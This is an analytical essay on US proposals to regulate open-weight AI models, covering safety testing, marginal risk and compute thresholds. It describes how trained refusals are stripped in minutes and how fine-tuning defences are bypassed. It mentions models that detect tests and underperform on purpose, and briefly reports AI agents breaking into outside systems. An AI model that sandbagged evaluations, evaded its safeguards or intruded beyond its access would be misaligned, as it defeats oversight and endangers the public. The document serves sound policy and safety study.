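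The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would treat risk mitigation as acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Independent organisations licensed by the government would apply this standard to the largest developers, those that over three years earn more than $5 billion and spend at least $10 billion on AI development. If a developer fell short, the organisation would recommend corrections, but this would not block the release. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend deployment only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk".

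On this standard, publication counts on both sides. It brings benefits that hosting doesn't, such as privacy, research and competition. It also brings the risk from altered copies, because the bill's definition of deployment includes making a model available for modification and copying. Some invented numbers show how the comparison could mislead:

| Arrangement | Expected benefit | Expected catastrophic harm | Net benefit |
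|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Published weights | 14 | 8 | 6 |

The published model passes, since its 14 units of benefit exceed its 8 units of harm. But compared with hosting, publishing adds 7 units of harm and only 4 of benefit. An evaluator who followed the bill's wording could therefore approve a release that leaves the public worse off than hosted access would. The bill could prevent this by requiring evaluators to compare publication with the safest arrangement that delivers most of the benefits.

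Anthropic's standard has the opposite problem, because it could stop releases that are worth their risk. If 8 units is a "significant" risk, the published model fails whether its benefits are 14 units or 1,400. The standard is easier to apply, however, because nobody has to put a value on research or competition.

The two texts may also differ on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it. The bill disregards information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore cite a textbook but probably not a rival's open-weight model. But the bill's weapons clause covers only assistance "that is not publicly available", and a developer might argue that a rival's downloadable model counts as publicly available. Anthropic's framework doesn't address the point.

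### Whether safeguards survive release

Someone who wants to remove a model's trained refusals can do so quickly. In May 2026 the Financial Times used a free tool to strip them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a syndicated copy of the Financial Times report, also describes tests with the AI safety group Alice. The altered models responded to questions about weapons, malware and child exploitation, including some that the original Llama model had refused. The tool's creator claimed that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, and that he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

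Google replied that every open model faces this problem and that it evaluates its models rigorously before launch. The reply is reasonable if those evaluations include tests of the model with its refusals removed. The newspaper's report gives no measure of how accurate or useful the altered models' answers were.

Wallace and colleagues measured what a model could do once it stopped refusing harmful requests. They trained the larger version of gpt-oss to comply with them, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without hurting its performance on general benchmarks. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, on puzzles from hacking competitions.

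OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below "High" capability in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology benchmarks and did worse on the rest. The two models scored about the same on average in tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit. The altered model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and it did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached "High".

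The refusals failed completely, but the model still passed because it lacked the dangerous capability they were supposed to block access to. That result applies only to a model from August 2025, when OpenAI considered even its best closed models well below High in cybersecurity. A more capable model could fail the same procedure.

OpenAI also judged gpt-oss by its marginal risk, and found that on most biology benchmarks another open-weight model already scored about as well. It had not given the rival models the same harmful training, so it probably underestimated what they could do. Özcan and colleagues object that the baseline changes as new models are released, and that OpenAI made the comparison under its own rules with no outside oversight. The changing baseline is a serious weakness, because if each developer may add a little danger to what is already available, small increases can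 add up to a large one without any model failing.

Because refusals are so fragile, some researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model altogether. EleutherAI's 2025 study *Deep Ignorance* starts from the idea that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help with one, even if it never refuses. The researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of the data for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

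*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that restoring the missing knowledge took up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, each a small update to the weights, on about 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words). It also reports that strict filtering is orders of magnitude more durable than safeguards added after pretraining. But filtering is less secure than these figures suggest, because Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data might be a greater obstacle for an attacker, but nobody has established how great.

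Filtering also leaves the model able to answer questions about biological threats if someone gives it a textbook or scientific paper that contains the answer. An evaluator should therefore let the model search for information during the test, as Wallace and colleagues did.

Results also depend on how thoroughly developers filter. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that cut. Casper and colleagues conclude from work like this that filtering can be durable when it removes whole fields of science, but does little about simpler tendencies such as toxic language. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

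Another approach is to train a finished model to resist later tampering. Its developers often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack these models, the best withstand only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues, and many ordinary safety methods fail within dozens. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, bypassed such defences without any fine-tuning, raising attack success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

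The gap between the inventors' results and the independent ones matters for licensing because a developer applying for permission will present its own tests. *TamperBench* (2026) attributes part of the problem to researchers choosing different attacks and measures. It offers a common set of nine attacks and tests them on 21 open-weight models. An authority could require similar tests, run by people who don't work for the developer.

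### Keeping dangerous knowledge separate

In the July Anthropic post where he denied wanting a ban, Amodei mentioned modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. The company AE Studio developed the method with Anthropic. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes adding small modules to a model and training it so that most of what it learns about a sensitive subject, such as virology, ends up in one module. The developer can then delete that module. It could in principle publish the weights without the virology module and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted laboratories.

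The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters (weights) and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a subject's module left the model almost as weak in that subject as if it had never been trained on it, and the ability was hard to restore by fine-tuning. By contrast, when the researchers used a method meant to erase the knowledge after training, the model recovered almost all of it.

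Modular training produced five versions of the model from one training run, while filtering needed five runs. It also worked better with imperfect labels. With labels removed from half the training data, the modules still captured much of the sensitive knowledge, and deleting those modules removed more ability than filtering did.

These are early results. The largest model had 5 billion parameters, while the bigger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, which is only a rough guide to whether they could help with a real attack. Anthropic acknowledges both limits and adds that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

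Removal worked better in larger models when the researchers compared each with a complete model of the same size, but the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A safety test measures absolute ability, so a very large model could lose a greater share of its virology knowledge than a smaller one and still retain enough to fail.

Later work supports the general pattern that keeping knowledge out early lasts longer than suppressing it afterwards. The protein study filtered viral proteins from the training data of biological models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at handling viral proteins but not other proteins, and the effect was stronger in the larger models. *DETER* (2026) instead suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining. The post-training methods it uses for comparison again offered only limited resistance. It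 also reports that a filter set to best balance its two kinds of error would have left 15% of the medical documents in the training data.

On present evidence, an evaluator should give trained refusals almost no credit against a determined attacker. Careful filtering of training data deserves some credit, in proportion to how hard it would be to reverse. Modular training may eventually deserve as much, but nobody has shown that it works in a model large enough to be dangerous.

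### Whether removable safeguards excuse a model from testing

The US government's voluntary review of advanced models apparently excludes open-weight ones. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants to end that exclusion. He considers a common argument for keeping it, which is that testing an open-weight model's guardrails is pointless because bad actors will use a version without them.

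MacCarthy replies that closed models can also lose their safeguards, through distillation or fine-tuning, and that developers shouldn't leave safeguards out just because someone could remove them. The comparison with closed models is weak. Distillation produces a different model and leaves the original's safeguards in place, and the developer normally keeps control when customers fine-tune a closed model. Once weights are published, one person can remove the refusals and give the altered copy to everyone else.

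His point about leaving safeguards out is sounder. Most people who use an open-weight model never alter it, and refusals protect them from some harmful answers. Refusals may also deter a casual troublemaker who doesn't know that altered versions exist. These are reasons to include safeguards, but they don't show that a model with removable ones is safe enough to publish.

A better reply to the argument for exclusion is to question its assumption that a safety test measures guardrails. An evaluator can instead test a copy with the guardrails removed. Removable guardrails then become a reason to test more thoroughly, because more depends on what the model can do without them. Some findings have nothing to do with guardrails. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a successor to the closed model that altered another company's systems. MacCarthy argues that the decision to publish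 can't excuse Meta from checking whether the new version would do the same, and this seems plainly right.

MacCarthy is less convincing on what should happen next. He thinks developers should have to reduce risks to acceptable levels, and that the government should ban dangerous models that fail testing. He does not specify whether the evaluator should test the shipped model or a modified one, although the result could depend entirely on that choice. A developer can pass a test of the shipped model by adding refusals that someone could remove in ten minutes, but if the evaluator tests a modified model, the kind of guardrails MacCarthy wants will barely affect the result.

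### When the test is wrong

A test can pass a dangerous model or fail a safe one. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 9 of them but also wrongly fails 9 of the 90 safe models. Half of the 18 models that fail are then safe, and 1 dangerous model passes. A stricter test might catch all 10 dangerous models but wrongly fail 27 safe ones, so that nearly three-quarters of the 37 models that fail would be safe. These numbers are invented, but when few models are dangerous, many of those that fail even a fairly accurate test are safe.

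A model can falsely pass a safety test by refusing to answer. gpt-oss scored zero because it refused, which would have been a false pass if the altered copy had turned out to be dangerous. Evaluators may also lack the skill or computing power of a real attacker, or try one kind of tampering when another would have worked. Casper and colleagues write that without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. Better techniques for drawing out a model's abilities may also appear after its release, so a result that was correct at the time could later be wrong.

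A model can falsely fail a safety test when the test assumes too strong an attacker. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. If gpt-oss had reached High after training that included this data, the result would have shown what a skilled, well-funded team could do with the model, whereas the threshold concerns what novices could do. Benchmarks can also mislead. Most of those in the study used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous work, and a model that answers questions about laboratory methods may be of little help in carrying them out.

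A stricter pass mark for open-weight models, which Tse and colleagues also recommend, would reduce false passes and increase false failures. A developer whose safe model fails can appeal, retest and publish later, but a model that waits six months for a second test may be obsolete by the time it is released, and a small developer may not be able to afford the wait.

Models that can tell a test from ordinary use are harder to evaluate. They might behave well only during the test, or deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous subjects. Harmful fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI did partly addresses the second problem, because rewarding the model for correct answers tends to bring out abilities it was holding back.

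Retraining a model doesn't work as a way to test for unsafe behaviour, because it changes the behaviour that evaluators want to observe. They would have to make the test look like real work, with realistic files, tools and deadlines, and could never be certain that the model hadn't detected the test.

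## Whether a ban on failing models bans open weights

Some critics of Anthropic say that a law requiring advanced models to pass safety tests would ban open weights without mentioning them. Iaso (2026) writes in the blog post *Anthropic posted cringe on main* that mandatory safety testing "is functionally a ban". Iaso expects officials to review models before release and thinks this would keep the technology inside big companies' laboratories. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* argues more cautiously that testing and a crackdown on distillation could significantly restrict open models.

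Banning models that fail official review doesn't in itself ban open weights, because closed models would go through the same review. Anyone who says it does needs a reason why open-weight models in particular would fail. Amodei himself supplied one when he conceded that guardrails are very difficult to apply to these models.

### The argument and its arithmetic

Putting the critics' conclusion together with Amodei's concession gives an argument with four premises:

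1. Above some level of ability, every general-purpose model has a dangerous capability.
2. A closed model above that level can still pass a safety test, because its developer's safeguards hold.
3. Once a model's weights are public, people can remove its safeguards.
4. The test counts this removal when it measures the model's risk.

It follows that above this level no open-weight release passes, although an equally capable closed model does.

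Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an authority passes any model whose residual risk is 10 units or less. A certain model poses 100 units of risk with no safeguards and 5 units with its safeguards intact. If the safeguards hold with probability p, then:

residual risk = 5p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 95p

If the developer publishes the weights and the safeguards hold with a probability of 0.1, the residual risk is 90.5 units and the release fails. To pass, the probability p must be at least 90/95, or about 0.95. A hosted model has to meet the same requirement. It passes narrowly at 0.95 (9.75 units) and fails at 0.9 (14.5 units).

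A probability of 0.95 is very demanding for published weights, because one person who succeeds can share the altered copy with everyone else. If 100 people separately try to remove the safeguards, each person's chance of success must be no more than about 1 in 1,900 for the safeguards to have a 0.95 probability of surviving every attempt. A developer that hosts the model instead can notice an attempt and repair the weakness before the next one.

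A model that poses only 8 units of risk without safeguards passes whether it is hosted or published. The next table extends the example to other models, on the assumption that safeguards remove 95% of any model's risk while intact, and stay intact with a probability of 0.95 on a hosted model and 0.1 on a published one.

| Risk without safeguards | Residual risk if hosted | Residual risk if published | Result |
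|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 7.2 | Both pass |
| 50 | 4.9 | 45.3 | Only the hosted model passes |
| 100 | 9.8 | 90.5 | Only the hosted model passes |
| 300 | 29.3 | 271.5 | Both fail |

On these assumptions, a published model passes if its risk without safeguards is below about 11 units, and a hosted model passes if that risk is below about 103. The rule treats the two differently only between those figures. Even in that range, an open-weight developer could pass by making the safeguards much harder to remove or by reducing what the model can do. Reducing capability is more realistic, because people can easily strip trained refusals.

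### Whether every advanced model is dangerous

A model can probably become very good at summarising letters or writing ordinary software without knowing how to enhance a virus. Data filtering and modular training are both attempts to separate such knowledge from the rest of what a model learns. If either works in large models, a developer could keep raising a model's general ability while keeping its biological risk low, and the premise would be false for biology.

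Hacking is harder to separate from legitimate work, because a model that can find software flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for an attacker. A single dangerous capability is enough for a model to fail safety testing, so the premise could be true because of cybersecurity alone.

The Manhattan Institute believes that an open-weight model can be both strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives and safe enough to release, although it calls the range of such models narrow. It proposes that American laboratories publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. In return, the laboratories would get antitrust protection when they cooperate on security. The proposal would be pointless if no useful open-weight model could pass the evaluations.

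OpenAI's gpt-oss is some evidence that an open-weight model can be competitive and stay within a safety limit, since it remained below the company's "High" threshold even after harmful fine-tuning. However, a model has to keep improving to stay competitive. If Chinese developers keep publishing stronger models and the safety limit doesn't change, the range of models that meet both conditions will narrow and could disappear.

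### Whether a closed model's safeguards hold

Users sometimes bypass closed models' refusals, thieves could steal the weights, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while running for their own developer. An honest evaluation might therefore find at most a 0.9 probability that a hosted model's safeguards hold, and the closed model in the example would then fail too. The rule would in that case stop dangerous models both open and closed.

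Changing the rule to meet this objection would make it fairer, but it wouldn't help an open-weight developer much. A developer whose hosted model fails because of weak filters can strengthen them, add monitoring or restrict access to vetted customers, and then apply again. None of these measures would bind someone who had downloaded the weights.

An authority can also have a hosted model withdrawn, as the American government did in June with Anthropic's Fable 5. This power is a safeguard, but it worries customers because a business that depends on a model could lose access to it. The Next Web reports that Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer also known as Z.AI, launched GLM-5.2 the day after Fable 5 was suspended. Zhipu cited the suspension as evidence that nobody could rely on American models.

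### Whether people will remove published safeguards

Of the four premises, this one has the strongest evidence, at least for trained refusals, which a free tool can remove in minutes. People who want to build weapons may not know how to remove safeguards, but they don't need to if altered copies are already available for download.

A better objection is that the premise describes current techniques, and researchers may develop safeguards that survive tampering. A rule that took the removal of safeguards into account would give developers a strong commercial reason to look for more durable ones, whereas an outright ban on open weights would not. An open-weight model that is too risky to publish this year might pass next year with better protection.

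### Whether the test has to count removal

Lawmakers choose what a test measures, so they could tell evaluators to test a model as its developer ships it and ignore later modification. In the example, evaluators would then assign 5 units of risk to both the hosted and the published model. Both would pass, and the implicit ban would disappear.

But the published model would still pose 90.5 units of risk, so regulators would learn little about misuse from a pass, and the public might wrongly take it as proof of safety. Lawmakers who want mandatory tests because they fear attacks can't sensibly leave the version attackers would use out of those tests.

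The argument also assumes that a model fails whenever its risk exceeds a fixed limit. The July text of the FRONTIER Act instead weighs risk against benefits, so a release with 90.5 units of risk could pass if its benefits were worth 100 units. The bill could therefore allow some highly capable open-weight models even if all four premises were true.

Anthropic's June framework has no such balancing, so the implicit-ban argument applies to it more directly. The argument applies less to the company's autumn draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Because the risk would also have to be near-term and very large, a developer could probably publish many models that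 would fail a strict test.

### Different kinds of ban

A category ban forbids everything of a certain kind, even examples that are safe. Representative Gottheimer's CHINA FIREWALL Act is a limited category ban. As MeriTalk describes it, the bill would keep Chinese-developed open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. A Chinese developer could not get an exemption by showing that its model was harmless.

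A conditional ban forbids only what fails to meet a stated requirement. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, also described by MeriTalk, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review a model before deployment, extendable by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

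Conditional bans can mention open release without forbidding it. Biometric Update describes a 2025 bill that would have prohibited deployment, expressly including open-source release, unless the developer complied with a federal evaluation programme. To publish its weights, a developer would have had to give evaluators the code, data and other material they requested.

A conditional ban can become a de facto ban on a category it never names if no member of that category can in practice meet its conditions. Suppose the NSA recommends that a developer monitor every user and close suspicious accounts. A company that hosts its model might manage this within weeks, but a company that publishes the weights never could. If the agency instead recommends removing virology papers from the training data, both companies can comply.

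By early December Congress had three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would make models meet government standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The third, a revised FRONTIER Act, contains no binding federal safety standards. Whether the SAFE AI Act would in effect ban capable open-weight models depends largely on standards that officials have yet to write.

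Iaso argues in a post that advocating what amounts to a ban is the same as advocating a ban. This is a fair warning to politicians, who are responsible for a rule's foreseeable effects even if they don't call it a ban. But banning only models that fail a test for catastrophic risk would treat most users very differently from banning all open weights. The insurer's modest letter-sorting model, for example, would be illegal only under the broader ban.

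Calling a rule a de facto ban also doesn't settle whether the rule is justified. If a city limits exhaust fumes and no two-stroke engine can meet the limit, the city has in effect banned them. Residents might still think the limit is reasonable because the fumes harm their lungs, and manufacturers remain free to invent a cleaner engine.

### Amodei's case and Masnick's

In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the risk of open models "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He welcomed industry proposals to test the most capable models and exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. He also questioned the open letter's claim that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology, a model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials, while defences would take years to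 put in place.

Testing protects developers from an authority that would otherwise refuse every open release on theoretical grounds alone. An official who assumed in 2025 that any large open-weight model was dangerous would have refused gpt-oss, which OpenAI's tests suggest would have been a mistake.

Testing can settle only part of the dispute. Evaluators can measure what a model does after someone removes its refusals, and how much work the removal takes. They can't determine whether the law should take that removal into account or how much risk it should accept. Testing a model also can't show how quickly a country could produce and distribute a vaccine. Lawmakers have to decide several of these matters in advance, and their decisions may determine whether any capable open-weight model can pass.

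Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, responded two days later in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). He accused Amodei of opposing a ban while seeking to outlaw the conditions that make good open-weight models possible. He mainly objected to the proposed crackdown on distillation. He argued that if tests catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, restricting distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors.

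Masnick's objection to testing was milder. He accepted that safety testing is important and that Amodei's proposal would cover Claude too. But he warned in Techdirt that legally mandated tests can turn into a box-checking exercise that only the largest companies can afford. His argument concerns cost and competition, and it would apply even if nobody could remove a model's safeguards.

Masnick's argument leaves out a reason Amodei had given for restricting distillation. Amodei's greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for war or repression. Distillation lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow, and Amodei's concern applies whether or not they publish the weights. Masnick is right that the crackdown adds little protection against individual criminals if every dangerous model already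 has to pass a test. He is also right that less distillation would probably make many harmless open-weight models worse.

His worry about the cost of testing applies less to Anthropic's actual proposal, which covers only very large developers. If a full evaluation cost $5 million, that would be 1% of revenue for a company that earned $500 million. Cost could still discourage open releases, because a company can expect to recover the money by selling a closed model but may decide that a model it gives away is not worth the expense.

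### Unequal results under one standard

Suppose two shops want to sell the same strong painkiller. One checks prescriptions, and the other leaves the drug on an open shelf. A rule against selling it without a prescription stops only the second shop. Most people would consider this fair because the difference between the shops affects who can get the drug.

The same reasoning can justify different decisions about open and closed models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks regulation should focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls, not on openness alone. An authority that followed this advice could stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model if nobody could enforce its controls after release, but still allow the same model as a hosted service. It could not block a harmless model just because it disapproved of open weights.

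Anthropic proposes a similar protection in its framework. A developer could be put at a disadvantage only for reasons related to its model's evaluation record or capabilities in the four risk areas. The developer's decision to publish the weights would therefore matter only if it affected the evaluation.

The rule would become unfair if evaluators tested one kind of model more carefully than the other. They might hire a skilled team to attack an open-weight model but accept a closed developer's own description of its filters. Suppose they assume that the closed model's safeguards hold with probability 0.95, when the true probability is 0.85. They would calculate a residual risk of 9.75 units and pass the model, although the actual risk is 19.25 units. To treat both developers alike, evaluators would have to attack the hosted service as well and count the chance that someone steals the model's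 weights.

Axios points out that closed developers stand to benefit from scrutiny of open models. That doesn't make a single standard unfair, but it is a good reason to have someone else set the pass mark and choose the evaluators.

An open-weight developer probably couldn't defeat the rule in an American court just by pointing to its unequal results. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study, concludes that litigation over restrictions on model release is unlikely to implicate equal protection, the constitutional guarantee against unjustified unequal treatment. It finds that an approval system might raise questions of procedural due process, the right to a fair procedure. That right could let an open-weight developer challenge the evaluator's assumptions about an attacker's skill and funding.

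### Which developers the thresholds catch

Anthropic's proposal would require tests only from developers that train a model with at least 10^25 operations and either earn at least $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend at least $1 billion a year on research. Any other developer could publish weights without the tests.

A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training operations as 6 × the number of parameters used for each token × the number of training tokens. A model that uses 30 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 5.4 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Using 100 billion parameters per token instead raises the total to about 1.8 × 10^25, which is above it. Many large open-weight models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so a model can have a very large total number of parameters and still fall below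 the threshold.

Meta, Google and OpenAI have all published weights and easily meet the financial test. For them, the main question is whether a particular open-weight model is large or capable enough to count as a covered model. Alibaba probably meets the financial test too. Specialist developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek are harder to place because their status depends on their annual research spending as well as the computing power used for each model.

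Revenue is an especially poor measure of an open-weight developer's influence. Cloud companies can earn money by hosting the developer's model, so the developer may have little revenue even if millions of people use the model. Such a developer would be exempt from Anthropic's proposal unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research.

Other American proposals set different limits. Broadband Breakfast has covered a failed Utah bill (*White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026) and a federal bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their systems (*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The table compares both bills with Anthropic's framework and the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

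| Proposal | Model threshold | Financial threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 operations | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research and development |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than 10^26 operations | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
| Utah's HB 286, heaviest duties | More than 10^26 operations | At least $500 million a year in earnings |
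| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million in computing costs | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |

The financial limits in the FRONTIER Act are much lower than those in Anthropic's framework, but its computing threshold is ten times higher. The Act would cover a laboratory as a large developer if it earned $100 million and spent $400 million on AI each year, and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Anthropic's framework would not cover that laboratory, but it would cover a richer company that the Act would miss, one that spends $1.5 billion a year but trains nothing above 3 × 10^25 operations.

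Anthropic's thresholds therefore weaken the claim that its proposal would ban open weights in general, since small developers could still release models as before. They also weaken the proposal as a safety measure, because an exempt laboratory could publish a model that would have failed safety testing, and that model would be as impossible to recall as one from Meta.

### A fixed line and cheaper models

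As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same level of ability. Suppose the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. A dangerous capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. By then, a developer could build a model with that capability while staying below Anthropic's threshold. If the original training cost $100 million, the new model would cost less than $4 million.

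A law that relied on computing power would miss a growing number of dangerous models. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and suggests that lawmakers might eventually add a threshold based on capabilities. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act already uses one. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* calls this approach tricky but great in theory. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether such a law covers it.

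The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, handles the problem badly. It tells the under secretary to set thresholds that capture dangerous models, taking better algorithms and hardware into account. These improvements would normally call for a lower computing threshold, but the bill lets the under secretary only raise it. Under the 2025 bill described by Biometric Update, the Secretary of Energy could have proposed a new definition, but Congress would have had to approve it by joint resolution.

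A threshold based on capability would still work as training got cheaper, but it would affect more open-weight releases over time. At first only a handful of rich companies could build a model above the threshold. Later, a university or a startup could do it, and eventually an ordinary general-purpose model might have abilities that only the most advanced models have today. If the threshold never moved and nobody found a way to separate the dangerous capabilities from the useful ones, the rule could end up stopping most useful releases, and critics would be nearly right to call it a ban on open weights.

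A fixed limit on risk can allow more capable models over time, because the same model becomes less dangerous as defences improve. Suppose that better software security halves the unsafeguarded risk of the example model each year. The risk would fall from 100 units to 50, 25 and then 12.5, and the developer could publish the weights after a little over three years. The rule would then delay the release, not prevent it permanently. This would require the authority to retest refused models or let developers reapply, and defences would have to improve faster than attackers learned to use the model. Amodei's concern about slow biological defences suggests that the wait could be much longer for some risks than for others.

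### California's SB 1047

In 2024 critics made the same charge against California's SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Early drafts required developers to be able to shut down their models, and could be read as extending that duty to every copy, including modified copies on other people's machines. In August, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the duty would devastate open-source development, because people would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might have to switch off.

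The final text addressed this objection by limiting shutdown to training and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". A company that had published its weights would have had to shut down its own copies, but not those that others had downloaded. The bill also limited a developer's responsibility for other people's work. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and assumed the developer's duties for it.

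The original developer remained partly responsible for cheaper changes. It had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and could not release the model if such a risk existed. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million, so the developer would have had to consider that possibility before release.

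The amendment therefore removed the impossible duty, but a version of the implicit-ban argument still applied. A developer would not have had to guarantee that nobody would misuse an altered copy, and what counted as reasonable care would have depended on the circumstances. But if a developer knew that its model could help cause mass casualties once someone removed the refusals, it would have found it hard to justify publishing the weights.

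Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 without resolving this question. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, introduced with Moran in July 2026, would bring back the shutdown duty at the federal level. The Department of Homeland Security would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. The act would exclude most models that developers give away, because an operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A very popular open-weight model with a profitable hosted version could still be covered. Congress could avoid imposing an impossible duty on its developer by using California's solution and limiting the requirement to copies the company controls.

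## What refusing a release would prevent, and what it would cost

If an authority refuses to let a developer publish a model that failed its safety test, people planning an attack can still use search engines, hosted models they may be able to trick, and any open-weight models that other developers have already published. The refusal prevents only the harm they could not do with these tools, which is called the release's marginal risk.

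### Estimating marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps, adapted from computer security, for estimating marginal risk. It applies them to two threats: attackers using open models to find software flaws, and people using the models to make sexual images of others without consent.

| Step | Finding software flaws | Sexual images without consent |
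|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who is behind it | Lone hackers, small groups or states automate the search for flaws | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools, some of them free | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already existed, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
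| 3. Describe the defences without open models | Defenders use layers of protection, run the same tools and reward people who report flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Many real incidents; users can fine-tune a model to depict a particular person |
| 5. Ask how easily defences could adapt | Fairly easily, since defenders can use AI too and know their own systems better | With difficulty, since many image models run on a phone or laptop |
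| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and better models don't change the balance dramatically | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

They rated the marginal risk of open models as low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images.

The fourth step depends on what the evaluator compares the release with. An open model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a virus adds nothing to the risk. An open release may be riskier than a hosted version of the same model, because a host can block misuse. But Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosts will succeed. A host may be unable to tell whether a request to find flaws in a program comes from the program's owner or a thief.

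Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. On their own, those six did not show that open models had made anything more dangerous, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

This evidence dates from February 2024, when Llama 2 was a typical open-weight model, so the ratings may no longer hold. This is especially true of the low rating for software flaws, which relied on there being no known cases and on an assumption about how better models would affect attackers and defenders. The method is less dated, but it isn't enough to decide whether to refuse a release. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the benefits of release and any dangers nobody has thought of yet.

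### One refusal or a rule for everyone

How much harm a refusal prevents depends on how soon another developer publishes an equivalent model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would cause 12 units of harm a year once its weights are public, and that another developer will publish an equivalent model after 4 months. Refusing the first release prevents 12 × 4/12 = 4 units of harm, because after that attackers can use the second model.

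Suppose that five developers plan to publish equally dangerous models in the same week. An evaluator who considers each release separately finds that the other four models would enable the same harm anyway. The marginal risk of each release is therefore close to zero, all five pass, and the public suffers 12 units of harm a year. A rule that stopped all five would prevent that harm until someone outside the rule published an equivalent model, but stopping only four would prevent almost none of it.

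An authority that can stop only one developer should treat the other developers' releases as fixed. A rule for every developer will change those releases, so an authority writing one should take that change into account.

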